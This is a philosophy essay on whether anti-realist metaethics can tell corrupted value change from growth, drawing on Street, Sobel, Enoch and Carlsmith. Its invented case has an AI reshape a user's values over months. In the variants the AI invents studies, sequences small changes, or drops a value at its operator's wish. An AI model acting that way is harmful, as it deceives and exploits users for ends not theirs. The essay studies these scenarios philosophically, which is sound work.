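# Whether anti-realist metaethics leaves any standard for mistaken or corrupted value change

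## What anti-realism denies and what a charge of corrupted values requires

Metaethics is the part of philosophy that studies whether moral judgments describe anything, whether any of them are true, and what would make them true. One of its main disputes affects how to judge a change in someone's values. When a person comes to care about new things and stops caring about old ones, other people call the change growth in some cases and corruption in others. Moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks would provide a standard for telling growth from corruption. If there are no such facts, it is unclear what separates the two.

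Here, a value change means a change in what a person holds to be worth pursuing for its own sake. Someone who drops one charity for another because the second saves more lives has changed her beliefs about means, while her values have stayed the same.

### Realism and its rivals

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, explains this independence using the example of Hitler. Realists grant that Hitler's depravity depended on what he valued, since he would not have been depraved if he had valued other things. But they hold that, given his values, he was depraved whatever stance he or anyone else took on it, then or after any amount of reflection. Philosophers call this stance-independence. Cuneo, in *Moral Stance-Independence*, also counts hypothetical attitudes as stances,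 so a theory that ties moral facts to what people would want under better conditions is not realist.

Anti-realism, as used here, is any view that denies moral facts independent of attitudes, whether or not it keeps talk of moral truth. Some anti-realists think there are no moral facts, while others think there are moral facts that depend on attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates this kind of dependence with a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon regardless of what people think, but its being worth $1000 does depend on what they think, since it would be worth more if everyone thought it was. Its price is still a fact that people can know, so an anti-realist can consistently claim moral knowledge. Anti-realism is also different from relativism. Someone who believes that different duties bind different castes, and that the universe simply is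 that way, is both a relativist and a realist.

Error theorists hold that moral judgments are meant to state truths but that none of them is true, much as an atheist thinks of religious assertions. According to *Realism Moral* (2014), they often argue that what people honour as moral comes from popular opinion, social pressure and emotion. An error theorist who argues this way cannot easily call a change of values corrupt, because on his account such influences produced the old values as well as the new ones. He also puts nothing in place of the missing moral facts, so we have to look for a standard in the other positions.

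Subjectivists hold that a person's attitudes fix what is valuable for her. On the simplest version her present attitudes do this. On more refined versions the authority belongs to the attitudes she would have after idealization, an imagined correction of them, for example by full information. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy keeps the word for a narrower thesis, that someone who makes a moral judgment reports her own attitudes.)

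Constructivists hold that a value judgment is correct if it withstands a specified kind of scrutiny from a person's practical standpoint, which consists of all the person's value judgments together with what follows from them and the non-moral facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* introduces the view with a question adapted from Plato's *Euthyphro*: do people value things because they are valuable, or are things valuable because people value them? Constructivists and subjectivists both give the second answer, and philosophers disagree about whether constructivism is a separate position. In *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, Greif (2025) argues that Street's version reduces to individual relativism.

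Expressivists hold that moral judgments express attitudes such as approval or plans and do not describe moral facts. In A. J. Ayer's early version, to say that stealing money is wrong is to say "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. But people argue from moral sentences, put them into conditionals and call them true, which they do not do with outbursts. Quasi-realists try to justify talk of moral truth, error and improvement on an expressivist basis. Blackburn (2002), in *Quasi-realism in moral philosophy*, explains that he chose the "quasi" because people talk as if there were a truth in such matters. He even sides with the realist on the question from the *Euthyphro*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* nevertheless treats quasi-realism as the heir of anti-realism, because a quasi-realist denies that moral facts explain anything.

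### The realist's short answer

A realist can say in a sentence what goes wrong when values change for the worse. If normative judgments represent the world, then, as Gamester (2021), in *Fallibility without Facts*, puts it, such a judgment is correct when the world is as the judgment represents it. A change in values is then bad when it leads away from the moral facts, whoever brought it about and however content the person is afterwards. (Whether anyone could put this answer to use in a real case is another matter.)

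No anti-realist can explain corruption as being led away from moral facts that are independent of our attitudes, though the reason differs from view to view. Error theorists think there are no moral facts to be led away from. Subjectivists and constructivists accept moral facts, but think they depend on attitudes, as the price of diamonds does, and a value change is a change in those attitudes. If what is valuable for a woman depends on what she cares about, then whoever alters what she cares about may also alter what is valuable for her, in which case she has not moved away from anything.

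The problem for expressivists is harder to see, because a quasi-realist will say the same things a realist says. He may say it is a fact that people ought to help strangers, and that someone who stops caring has lost sight of this fact. But on the deflationary account of truth that many expressivists accept, "it is a fact that" adds nothing to the judgment that follows it. Gamester concludes that a speaker who talks of facts in this sense can restate her moral views in new words but gains no way of understanding how those views could be wrong. Someone whose values had just changed in the opposite direction could restate hers just as easily.

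### Mistake, corruption, exploitation

Someone who complains that a friend's values have gone bad may mean that the new values are mistaken, that something corrupted the change, or that somebody exploited the friend. A value is mistaken if its content is wrong by some stated standard. A value change is corrupted if it is defective because of the process that produced it, or because it damaged the person's ability to judge values. Exploitation here means that an agent uses a weakness in how a person forms values to change those values for an end that is not hers.

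Whether a value is mistaken, whether it was acquired in a bad way and whether someone exploited the person who holds it are separate questions. A man can read widely, argue in good faith for years and come to feel contempt for the poor. Most people would call his value mistaken, but there may be nothing wrong with how he reached it. Suppose instead that an accidental blow to the head makes a miser generous. Few would call his generosity a mistake, but a blow to the head hardly seems a good way to acquire it. Whatever else is wrong with the change, nobody has exploited him, because the blow was an accident.

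Exploitation needs a more careful definition, because in ordinary use, calling something exploitation already implies that it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines it as taking unfair advantage of someone, but notes that nobody condemns a chess player for exploiting a weakness in his opponent's defence. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, leaves unfairness out and defines exploiting a person as making use of her by taking advantage of a vulnerability. People usually find this shameful to do and degrading to suffer, but it is not wrong by definition. The definition above follows Wood on this point, so showing that someone exploited a person does not yet show that he wronged her. It also does not require that she end up worse off. Philosophers recognize that exploitation can benefit both sides, and most think that what makes it wrong is unfairness rather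 than harm. If a change leaves a person happier, or even makes her a better person, that alone does not clear whoever changed her.

Much of the relevant philosophical work is about manipulation. The standard examples concern single choices. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Irving tries to get Tonya to do one thing rather than another by nagging her, exaggerating the advantages or making her feel guilty. Writers on free will use the same word for something far more drastic, the reprogramming of all or most of a person's mental states, for example by neurological engineering or brainwashing. Few philosophers have examined how the two are related. A long series of conversations that remakes what someone cares about doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the means could be Irving's but the result is closer to reprogramming.

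### What a replacement for moral facts has to do

If a standard is to do the work of moral facts in charges like these, it has to meet three requirements.

A charge of corrupted values requires a standard that leaves a gap between what a person values and what is correct for her to value. Gamester offers a deliberately silly standard that leaves no gap, on which a normative judgment is correct if and only if I agree with it. Anyone who adopts this standard can never be mistaken. Many people suspect that expressivism has much the same result, but Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, finds this surprisingly hard to show except for the most fundamental errors. Anti-realists in general can leave a gap. As Street points out, a constructivist can allow that a person has a reason she does not believe she has, if she would judge that she has it in reflective equilibrium, the state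 in which her judgments fit together after reflection. The anti-realist denies only that there is evaluative truth independent of the whole set of attitudes that people hold or would hold on reflection. This allows a gap between one judgment and all the others, though the gap is harder to maintain when a change affects most of the others too.

The standard's verdict must also not change merely because the person's values have changed. Suppose a woman who despises flattery gradually comes to live for it. Beforehand she would have called this a degradation, but afterwards she says that she has finally learned to enjoy herself. Anyone who judges by whatever she values at the time has to give opposite verdicts on the same event, and will be most lenient towards the most thorough influence. She can still object to an influence that changes her taste, unless it also changes her opinion of such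 changes. New evidence, or a consideration that she had overlooked, may still justify a new verdict. Always siding with the earlier values would keep the verdict stable, but it would also count every reform of a bad character as a loss.

Finally, the standard must distinguish exploitation from honest persuasion and from conversion, meaning any deep change of values, religious or not, whether it comes through argument, an example, an illness or a friendship. Few would accept a standard that treats every influence other than coercion and rational persuasion as manipulation, and all manipulation as wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation calls this position radical, because it would make rational persuasion the only legitimate form of influence. It would, for example, condemn a friend whose warmth made somebody less bitter.

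Secrecy looks like a better mark of manipulation, but an incomplete one. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits framing effects and misdirection well. It fits nagging and guilt trips poorly, since they are hard to miss and people still commonly call them manipulative. *Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects the trickery account, which it describes as the most influential. On that account, a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms of belief, desire or emotion. An anti-realist can use this account without assuming any moral facts, because it judges manipulation by the manipulator's own norms. But it also implies that someone with strange enough norms, who sincerely thinks people ought to desire whatever profits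 him, would not count as manipulating anybody.

### Ines and the AI

An invented case helps keep these questions separate. Ines gives a tenth of her income to strangers in need. Over six months she talks regularly with an AI, and by the end she cares only about cultivating herself. The need of strangers no longer strikes her as a reason to do anything. This is not a change in her beliefs about means, since she has not concluded that gifts do no good. Self-cultivation is a respectable aim to which many thoughtful people have devoted their lives, so the case does not depend on an obviously monstrous outcome. Four versions of the case begin and end this way but differ in what the AI did in between, and a fifth concerns somebody else.

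In FACTS the AI used true evidence and argument. True information can still mislead when it is selective, so suppose the AI also laid out what counted against its case. The persuasion was then as fair as a conversation can make it, which leaves only the content of the new value to object to. Anyone who still thinks something went wrong has to say what is wrong with caring only about oneself, and by what standard.

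In FALSEHOOD, the AI invented its evidence, perhaps studies in which donors grow resentful and the people they help come to despise them. This version isolates false belief about non-moral matters. Realists and anti-realists can identify that defect in the same way, because neither needs a moral fact to establish that a study does not exist. They still have to settle how the false belief bears on the value, and whether Ines's old concern would come back if somebody told her the truth.

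In STEPS, the AI chose the order and timing of a series of small changes. Ines approved each one beforehand but never considered them as a whole. The AI might have begun with her wish to feel less guilty about a free evening, and only months later raised the question of whether strangers had any claim on her evenings. The case isolates the path of the changes, because the AI said nothing false and there was no single moment at which it overrode her judgment. One defence of the AI is that every conversation has some order, so it had to choose one. People defend nudges, which are subtle and deliberate influences on choice, with a similar argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation replies that passengers on a crowded subway car cannot avoid bumping into one another, but this does not entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival out of the closing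 door. However, a good teacher also chooses the order and timing of what she teaches, and nobody thinks she is doing what that man does.

In TIDYING, Ines cared about both strangers and her own cultivation, but did not have enough time and money for both. The AI removed the conflict by dropping the value that its operator, the company running it, wanted gone. Her values now fit together better, but they would fit together equally well if the AI had dropped the other one. This version therefore separates coherence from the choice of which value to keep. It is also the only version whose description includes somebody else's end, which the definition of exploitation requires.

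In RESCUE, the AI uses the same method as in STEPS to turn a different person, a bigot, into a decent man. He too approves each small change before it happens. Anyone who condemns STEPS because of the AI's method must condemn RESCUE on the same ground or find a difference between the two cases. The obvious difference is that the bigot became a better person, but that is a judgment about the content of his values, and he would have disputed it six months earlier.

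## Subjectivism: testing values against what a better-informed self would want

On the simplest subjectivist view, something is valuable for a person if and only if she values it now. A subjectivist who holds this view can still criticize what people do. In Bernard Williams's example, a man who wants gin is about to drink petrol because he thinks it is gin, which would be a mistake given what he wants. People can also misread their own attitudes or have attitudes that conflict. But if someone values something for its own sake and knows that she does, the simple subjectivist has nothing to check that value against.

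*Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) objects that simple subjectivism makes everyone infallible. If disapproving of something is enough to make it wrong for the person who disapproves, she is already as morally discerning as she could be. She cannot make moral progress and has no reason to reflect. She cannot decline morally either. The need of strangers matters for Ines when she starts talking to the AI but not six months later, and on this view she is right both times. Even in FALSEHOOD, a simple subjectivist can object only while her new attitude depends on the invented studies. Once she values self-cultivation for its own sake, he has to say that it is valuable for her.

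The view also gets everyday cases wrong. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, which would be bad for her because, unknown to her, they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. He also points out that someone who has never tasted pineapple, and has no desire to, might love it, in which case eating it would be good for them. Most subjectivists have concluded that authority belongs to the attitudes people would have if they were better informed.

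### How idealization works

An idealizing subjectivist starts with a person's actual attitudes and asks what they would be after some correction, usually more information or experience. He then gives the corrected attitudes authority over her present ones. In Sobel's example, the woman wants to marry but would stop wanting to if she saw in detail what the marriage would be like. The subjectivist concludes that the marriage would not be good for her today, even though she has never gone through the correction and still wants to marry.

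Subjectivists hold that a well-informed person's wishes determine what would benefit her. This is a stronger claim than that her wishes are good evidence of what would benefit her, which everyone can accept. In Sobel's terms, the right sort of desire grounds the truth about what is good for someone and does not merely track it. Kawall likewise explains that in ideal observer theories, the observer's favourable attitude makes an action right, rather than responding to a rightness the action already had.

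Philosophers have specified the correction in very different ways. Roderick Firth, in a 1952 article, started from the reactions of an ideal observer rather than the attitudes of the person being judged. This observer knows every non-ethical fact, can vividly perceive or imagine all of them, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but is otherwise a normal human being. For Firth, to call an act wrong is to claim that any such observer would react to it in a certain way. His view is still anti-realist as defined here, because the definition includes hypothetical attitudes.

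Firth's theory has an advantage in Ines's case because its verdict does not depend on her attitudes, so the AI cannot change the verdict by changing them. An observer who vividly imagined what the strangers go through would presumably disapprove of her new indifference. But this result depends heavily on Firth's decision to make the observer disinterested. Ines now sides with herself, and she can reasonably ask why she should care how somebody who takes no side would feel. The observer must also be normal in other respects, so an influence that reached almost everybody could change what is normal, and with it the standard.

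In a 1979 book, Richard Brandt proposed testing a person's desires against facts and logic. In a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, the person repeatedly brings the relevant available information to mind, as vividly as possible and at moments when it could affect her. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or result from it. Brandt excluded other influences, such as the prestige of a speaker, evaluative language, and rewards and punishments, which would rule out much of what people ordinarily call persuasion. However, the test depends only on which desires the person has afterwards, so a desire passes even if somebody instilled it so deeply that no information could dislodge it.

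Peter Railton's version, from 1986, has the informed self give advice. Railton's traveller Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk, without realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton asks what the informed Lonnie wants for the actual one, and not what he wants for himself, since someone who knows everything might have quite different needs. He wanted an account on which a person's good is not, in the words that Sobel quotes, "intolerably alienating". (Railton considers himself a moral realist. But he makes a person's good depend on her idealized attitudes, which is subjectivism in the sense used here.)

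In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, David Lewis (2009) counts something as a value exactly when people like us would tend to value it in ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, so a smoker may desire cigarettes without valuing them because he would rather not have the desire. The ideal condition is the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. Sobel notes that this requires accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth.

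Lewis himself listed "Who are 'we'?" among the questions his definition raises. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, considers the case in which we do not all share the same disposition. A relativist can reply that values differ between people with different dispositions. This keeps the theory consistent, but it also gives a convenient defence to someone who reshapes another person's dispositions, because he can say that he has moved her into a group for whom different things are values.

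### What is there to correct?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, argues that a person who wants to know the time has good reason to replace a weak battery in her watch because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, the watch could not be slow, and a new battery would not make it more accurate. Subjectivists hold that a person's attitudes make things valuable, so it is unclear what her attitudes could become more accurate about when a subjectivist imagines improving them.

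A subjectivist could reply that idealized attitudes give more plausible results than actual ones; for example, they do not favour the doomed marriage. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument but thinks it is not enough, because one could construct many theories with the same plausible results, and he wants a further reason to accept this one. His demand matters a great deal for charges of corruption. Nearly everyone agrees that brainwashing is not a way of idealizing someone. But a subjectivist who excludes it because he already thinks its results are bad is relying on a standard of good and bad results that his theory was supposed to supply.

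Lewis had suggested another reply, which appeals to how people justify their views about value. When we are unsure whether we want something, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust the desire that results. Enoch accepts that people do this, but he thinks the best explanation is that they believe, perhaps without noticing, that values are there to be discovered. He therefore denies that the practice is evidence that idealized attitudes make things valuable. He does allow subjectivists to say openly that they are revising the ordinary idea of value and keeping as much of the practice as they can. Sobel observes that this is a large concession, since Lewis, Brandt and Railton all presented their theories in roughly this way.

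Sobel's main reply uses the example of testing which ice cream flavour someone likes best. The testers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, vary the serving order, and run the test blind so that nobody steers it towards a preferred answer. They don't need to think there is a flavour she ought to like. The precautions make sense because there is a fact about what each flavour is like for her to eat, and the taste of toothpaste can hide that fact.

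According to Sobel, idealization works in the same way. It improves a person's grasp of what her options would be like, which is a non-moral fact that does not depend on her desires. If a woman wants a marriage that she badly misunderstands, then in a sense she wants it only as she falsely imagines it. If her desire would survive an accurate picture, it is more truly a desire for that marriage. A subjectivist who thinks desires matter therefore has a reason, from within his own view, to give informed desires more weight.

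Enoch also claimed that subjectivists ought to start from actual desires, because their whole aim was to connect a person's good to the person as she is. Sobel finds this unconvincing, because a visitor who asks local people where to eat does not feel alienated from the desires she forms on their advice, while many people do feel alienated from some of the desires they already have. Enoch remained unpersuaded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dorsey thinks both sides overlooked how many roles idealization can play in a subjectivist theory, and argues that subjectivism requires it, though not in the form most subjectivists favour.

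Sobel seems right that a subjectivist can justify correcting a person's picture of her options. That is enough to answer the question about the watch. But his argument justifies only accuracy. Many philosophers also want the idealized self to be calm, empathetic, consistent or free of bias, and an accurate view of the options does not obviously require any of these. A furious man may see exactly what his revenge would be like, so a subjectivist who wants the idealized self to be calm needs another argument for that.

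Sobel's analogy also works best when the information leaves the person unchanged. A taster can cleanse her palate and try the next flavour in much the same state as before. Sobel recognizes that much of life does change the person. In earlier work he argued that nobody could compare all of her possible first kisses, because after the first few she could no longer experience another as someone who had never kissed anyone. Six months of conversation about what matters in life is much more like the kisses than the tasting. By the time Ines understands what a life of self-cultivation is like, she may also have become someone who wants it, and it is hard to say how much of her new desire comes from seeing the option clearly.

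A referee for Sobel's article raised a related worry. Perhaps the taster had always wanted a flavour she would enjoy, and the test only tells her how to get it. On this reading, information improves her beliefs about means but should not change her ends. Donald Hubin defends a subjectivism of this kind, in which only people's actual intrinsic desires have authority. Sobel answers that Enoch rejects Hubin's view too, so this cannot be what Enoch meant. That is a fair reply to Enoch, but it does not help much with Ines. One of her ends changed, and the question is when information that changes an end has improved it.

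### Carlsmith's three problems

Idealizing subjectivism was something like the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's best guess about ethics before he set out his doubts about it. He groups these doubts under circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.

The circularity appears when a subjectivist tries to say which corrections count. Both reading a history book and suffering a blow to the head can change a person's attitudes. A realist can say that the book tends to bring people closer to the truth about value, but a subjectivist has no such truth to appeal to until he has chosen a procedure for correcting attitudes. He might let each person's present attitudes determine the procedure, but then her views about how to reflect become infallible, even if she is content to settle her values by staring at hypnotic patterns on a screen. If he instead appeals to the procedure she would choose if she were idealized,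 he needs another procedure for idealizing her. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that cannot agree on a voting system to choose one by using the best voting system.

A subjectivist could try to stop the regress by accepting any procedure that people would approve of after going through it. Carlsmith thinks this test is much too easy to pass. Someone who can brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips can probably also make her believe that the brainwashing helped her see the truth.

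Indeterminacy remains even if everyone agrees that the procedure should include full information. If what a person knows now does not settle which of two basic values she should give up, it is not clear why knowing more would. She may also end up with different values depending on what she learns first. And someone with full information would be very different from her. Carlsmith imagines a descendant of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, which wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light for reasons it cannot explain to him. He cannot tell whether this being has understood something wonderful or gone wrong, and he doubts that subjectivism supplies an answer.

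He considers some hopeful replies. Perhaps most reasonable procedures lead to the same values, or at least agree on a good deal. For example, very few people's idealized selves would devote their lives to eating bricks. People also use many vague words without trouble, so a subjectivist might accept a vague standard of value too. This seems a reasonable defence against someone who demands perfect precision, but it helps less when the dispute is between two ways of life that thoughtful people lead, as in Ines's case.

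Carlsmith uses "passivity" to mean treating one's idealized self as an authority whose verdict one can only discover and obey. Suppose someone thinks she should do whatever she would do with full information, and then she gets that information. When she asks what she should do, the answer is whatever she would now do, which is what she was trying to decide. At some point she has to choose without copying anybody. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend is free to reject that self. He concludes that subjectivism ought to be closer to existentialism than many of its defenders recognize, because people partly create their values by choosing.

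This picture is attractive for someone deciding how to live, but it makes charges of corruption harder to support. If Ines helps create her standard by choosing, she can choose self-cultivation after the six months just as legitimately as she could have chosen charity before them. A critic may prefer to listen to the Ines who would have stayed generous, but on Carlsmith's view that is the critic's own choice, and Ines does not have to share it.

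### The same facts in a different order

An invented example shows how the order in which someone learns facts can by itself determine their values. Daniel is mildly generous and has never thought much about why. He is about to learn two sets of facts. One is a set of accounts by parents whose children died of malaria, detailed enough for him to imagine their lives. The other is psychological research showing that people feel more sympathy in response to a single face than to a large number, and that the feeling fades with repetition.

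If Daniel reads the accounts first, he comes to care about these families. When he then reads the research, he takes it as a warning that he can't rely on his feelings to help them. He sets up a monthly donation that does not depend on his mood, and he concludes that a stranger's suffering matters as much as a friend's.

If he reads the research first, he learns to distrust his sympathy as a quirk that anyone with a good photograph can trigger. The parents' accounts still make him cry, but he recognizes the reaction from the research and waits for it to pass. He settles on caring about the people whose lives he shares, and he thinks of his old generosity as a kind of suggestibility.

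Daniel learns the same true facts in both orders. Telling him that the order affected his values may not change them. The Daniel who read the accounts first will think the other hardened himself against suffering before he had looked at any, and the Daniel who read the research first will think the other gave in to his feelings before he had learned to be careful. Each can explain the other's values as the result of a bad order, and each can reread everything without changing his mind.

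A subjectivist might require Daniel to take in all the facts at once, but no human being can do that, and I doubt that a mind that could would show us anything about Daniel. Alternatively, the subjectivist might count as valuable for Daniel only what he would value regardless of the order in which he learned the facts. This option seems more honest, and it would still support many of his values, such as his attachment to his friends. But it wouldn't tell the subjectivist whether the suffering of strangers matters as much as the suffering of Daniel's friends.

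### Which Ines?

Nobody has influenced Daniel yet, so the subjectivist can at least start from his current attitudes. The AI has already changed Ines, so a subjectivist judging that change must decide whether to idealize the attitudes she had before it or the ones she has now. The theories of Brandt, Railton and Lewis do not obviously settle this, because they start from a person as she actually is, and Ines was an actual person both before and after the change.

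If we start from the later Ines, our starting point includes everything the AI did to her. More information can then undo only the effects that respond to information. The more thorough the AI was, the less this correction can do.

A subjectivist needs a reason to prefer the earlier Ines, even if she may seem the safer choice. He cannot say that the later attitudes are corrupt, since the test was meant to find that out. If he always prefers the earlier person, then he must judge RESCUE by what the bigot would want, or at least what a well-informed version of the bigot would want. Other anti-realist standards also face the conflict between earlier and later values, but it is especially serious for a subjectivist, because he counts attitudes as the only source of value and now has two sets of them.

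In FALSEHOOD, a subjectivist can still call the change corrupted, because it depended on a false belief about what giving does to people. If the earlier Ines had known that the studies did not exist, she would have had no reason to turn away from strangers. Sobel's account fits well here, because Ines turned against giving as the AI had falsely described it.

Whether her new value is mistaken is a separate question, which depends on how she responds to learning the truth. If her concern for strangers comes back, both starting points imply that the value was a mistake. But suppose it doesn't come back. After months of learning Greek and playing the cello, she knows exactly what this life is like and still wants it for its own sake. A subjectivist who starts from the later Ines must then accept that self-cultivation is valuable for her, even though a lie led her to it. He can still criticize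 how she came to value it.

He has much less basis for criticism in FACTS. The AI presented true evidence on both sides, and the earlier Ines changed her mind in response. This is a small, real instance of the correction that idealizing subjectivists recommend. They could object that it was incomplete, because Lewis would also require her to imagine vividly what the strangers' lives are like, and she may not have done this during six months of argument. If doing so would revive her concern, her new value is mistaken by her own informed standard. Otherwise, idealizing subjectivists have no remaining objection.

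One of Carlsmith's examples closely resembles FACTS. An altruist learns that a novel containing no falsehoods or errors of logic tends to turn its readers into egoists and would do the same to him. Before reading it, he sees the book as something like brainwashing, but he knows that afterward he would think it had opened his eyes. Full information seems to include the book's contents, so a subjectivist who insists on full information apparently has to require him to read it.

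Smith (1989) offers a way to call Ines mistaken. He proposes that an act is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating in accordance with valid principles of reason. His example is a principle of limited altruism, which holds that if a person can relieve someone's pain by doing something, then doing it is desirable, other things being equal. Ines no longer sees strangers' need as a reason to act, so if this principle is valid, she is reasoning badly. Smith thinks moral disapproval requires this kind of mistake, because without it, calling a man malignant would be much like remarking that he comes from Berlin.

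Smith's proposal would give the critics of FACTS what they want only if such principles are valid. Smith accepts that if none is, judgments of rightness in his sense are strictly speaking all false, though he would consider revising the concept instead. An anti-realist also has to explain what makes a principle of altruism valid for someone whose attitudes, even when fully informed, do not support it. Saying that it is valid whatever anyone's attitudes are would be realism about that principle.

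In STEPS, a subjectivist has to find out whether the order of the considerations mattered. If they would have brought Ines to self-cultivation in any reasonable order, he can treat the case like FACTS. If she is like Daniel, her idealized attitudes are indeterminate, and the AI used one of several possible orders. He cannot then call the value she reached mistaken just because another order would have led to a different one. Her approval of each step does not help him tell which case he is facing, since she might also have approved each step of a different series.

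Carlsmith discusses one possible test for the problem, which counts against a method of persuasion if it would have worked whatever its content. RESCUE suggests that the AI's method can lead people in very different directions. But as Carlsmith points out, people also become attached to whatever town and family they grow up in. The usual objection to such influences is that they are unreliable guides to the truth, and subjectivists cannot use this objection when the truth in question is about basic values.

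A better option is to require that Ines also learn that the AI arranged the order, and why. People sometimes give up a value when they find out where it came from. Someone who is passionate about a cause may lose interest when she realizes she took it up to impress a friend. But the earlier Ines might well have refused if she had been told the whole plan in advance, while the later Ines, told afterwards, might be grateful for the AI's patience. Both would be responding to the same true information, so a subjectivist cannot decide between them by adding more. He would have to look at what else Ines cares about, such as whether it matters to her that she makes up her own mind.

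## Constructivism: testing a value against one's other values

Street's constructivism tests a value against the person's other values, without imagining a better-informed self. For example, the judgment that Ines has a reason to help strangers has to withstand scrutiny from the standpoint of her other values. Passing this test is what makes something a reason for a person, according to the definition in Street's 2008 article "Constructivism about Reasons", which Guardo quotes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*.

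Many philosophers define constructivism by a procedure. Southwood, in *Constructivism About Reasons*, explains the idea with John Rawls's remarks on gambling. If people bet voluntarily on fair terms and nobody cheats, whatever distribution of money results is fair, because there is no other standard to check it against. A similar standard for value change would count whatever values come out of an honest process as the right ones. Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, considers the procedural definition inadequate and defines constructivism by the practical standpoint instead. She tests a value by how it fits with the person's other values. Its origin matters only if the person has views about how it was acquired.

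Street also separates value judgments from desires. *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010), a blog commentary on her article, describes her example of a man who will die unless a surgeon amputates his diseased leg. He can want both to live and to keep the leg without having to give up either desire. But if he judges that he has reason to live, he is committed to having a reason to lose the leg, whether or not he wants to. The contrast depends on treating a desire as a passing conscious whim, and it is weaker if desires include a person's settled aims.

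### How a person can be wrong by her own lights

Suppose a woman judges that she has conclusive reason, meaning reason enough to settle the matter, to get to Rome immediately. She knows that flying is the only way. Street thinks she cannot also judge, in full awareness, that she has no reason at all to board a plane. If she says she has no reason to board one, then on Street's view she does not really hold the judgment about Rome.

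Now suppose she doesn't know that flying is the only way to get there. According to Street, she still has a reason to board a plane, because judging that one must reach an end already involves judging that one has reason to take the necessary means, whatever they turn out to be. Similarly, a donor who cares about relieving suffering as such, but has never thought about farm animals, may have reasons to help them that would surprise her.

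False beliefs lead to error too, because the test uses the actual non-moral facts, not the person's beliefs about them. If a judgment Ines makes depends on the invented studies in FALSEHOOD, it fails the test, however firmly she believes the studies. But if she now values self-cultivation independently of the studies, the constructivist faces the same difficulty as the subjectivist.

*Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a Harvard course, questions one step in this reasoning. Suppose a mother judges that her son has conclusive reason to become a doctor, which he cannot do without studying chemistry. Her judgment implies that he has a reason to study chemistry, but nobody would conclude from this that he actually has one. Yet when the woman bound for Rome judges her own case, Street does move from what her judgment implies to what reasons she has. The handout accepts that this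 move may be right but argues that it needs the normative assumption that a person's own judgments decide her reasons. Street had claimed to make no such assumption and only to describe what valuing involves.

### What makes one value more central than another

Beth judges that she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her and conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she has a fatal allergy. If both judgments were true, she would have conclusive reason to eat the chili and conclusive reason not to eat it. Street avoids this contradiction by giving priority to the deeper judgment.

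For Street, the depth of a judgment depends on how strongly the person holds it and how central it is to her whole web of value judgments. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* explains centrality in terms of support. Beth's concern for her health supports, and is supported by, many other things she takes herself to have reason to do, while very little depends on her eating this chili. A strongly held judgment need not be central, since a football supporter may care intensely about his club without much else in his life depending on it. A judge may also rely on fairness in almost everything she does without feeling anything in particular about it.

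Street has to explain why a person's more deeply held values should decide. She answers that the question is about this person's reasons, not somebody else's, and that a person should, in an important sense, be identified with her strongest and most central values. The handout replies that this is a further normative assumption. People who have broken with their upbringing might agree with that objection, since some of them regard their most deeply rooted values as the least their own.

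The commentary tests the idea on Mark, a surgeon who has devoted his life to the sick. Someone offers him a large sum to botch an operation, with little risk of being caught. Judged by depth, he should refuse, because accepting would go against almost everything he has stood for. The commentary raises the possibility that Mark might take the offer as a chance to remake himself, and its only reply is that this would require a much bigger overhaul. It presents a bad person with a chance to become good as a harder problem. Under the same rule, someone with cruelty at the centre of his values should resist a stray impulse of kindness.

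Suppose the bigot in RESCUE also prizes hospitality and fair dealing, and that more of his life rests on these values than on his contempt for a particular group. Decency then followed from his own values all along, and a constructivist can say that the AI brought him closer to what he already had reason to do. The constructivist can also condemn STEPS, provided that Ines's concern for strangers was deeper than any value of hers that conflicted with it. But if the man organized his friendships, his politics and his pride around his bigotry, then the bigotry is the deeper value, and the constructivist has no reason of this kind to welcome the change.

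Depth gives no answer when two conflicting values are equally deep. The article on indeterminacy describes a woman at a café who judges both that she ought to have the soup rather than the salad and that she ought to have the salad rather than the soup. On Street's account, someone who makes two openly conflicting judgments like these has not really made either. The article objects that the woman then has no reason to choose either dish, although both are cheap, pleasant and filling. Her judgment that she ought to eat something does not give her a reason to choose either one, because neither is necessary for that. If Street said that people also have reasons to take any sufficient means, a hungry person would have some reason to kill herself, since that would end her hunger too.

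Street also says that a person whose values conflict may already have implicit views about how much of one thing to give up for another. Without such views, the person may face a real dilemma, though Street suspects that many apparent dilemmas come from ignorance. Some conflicts may require what Street calls a radical choice, which is a choice made for no reason.

### Three values that cannot all be kept

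According to the handout, conflicts between three or more judgments need further rules. Nora thinks she must never lie, must keep any secret a friend tells her, and must never refuse her sister an answer. A friend tells her in confidence that he is ill, and her sister asks what they talked about. Nora now has to lie, betray the secret or refuse her sister an answer.

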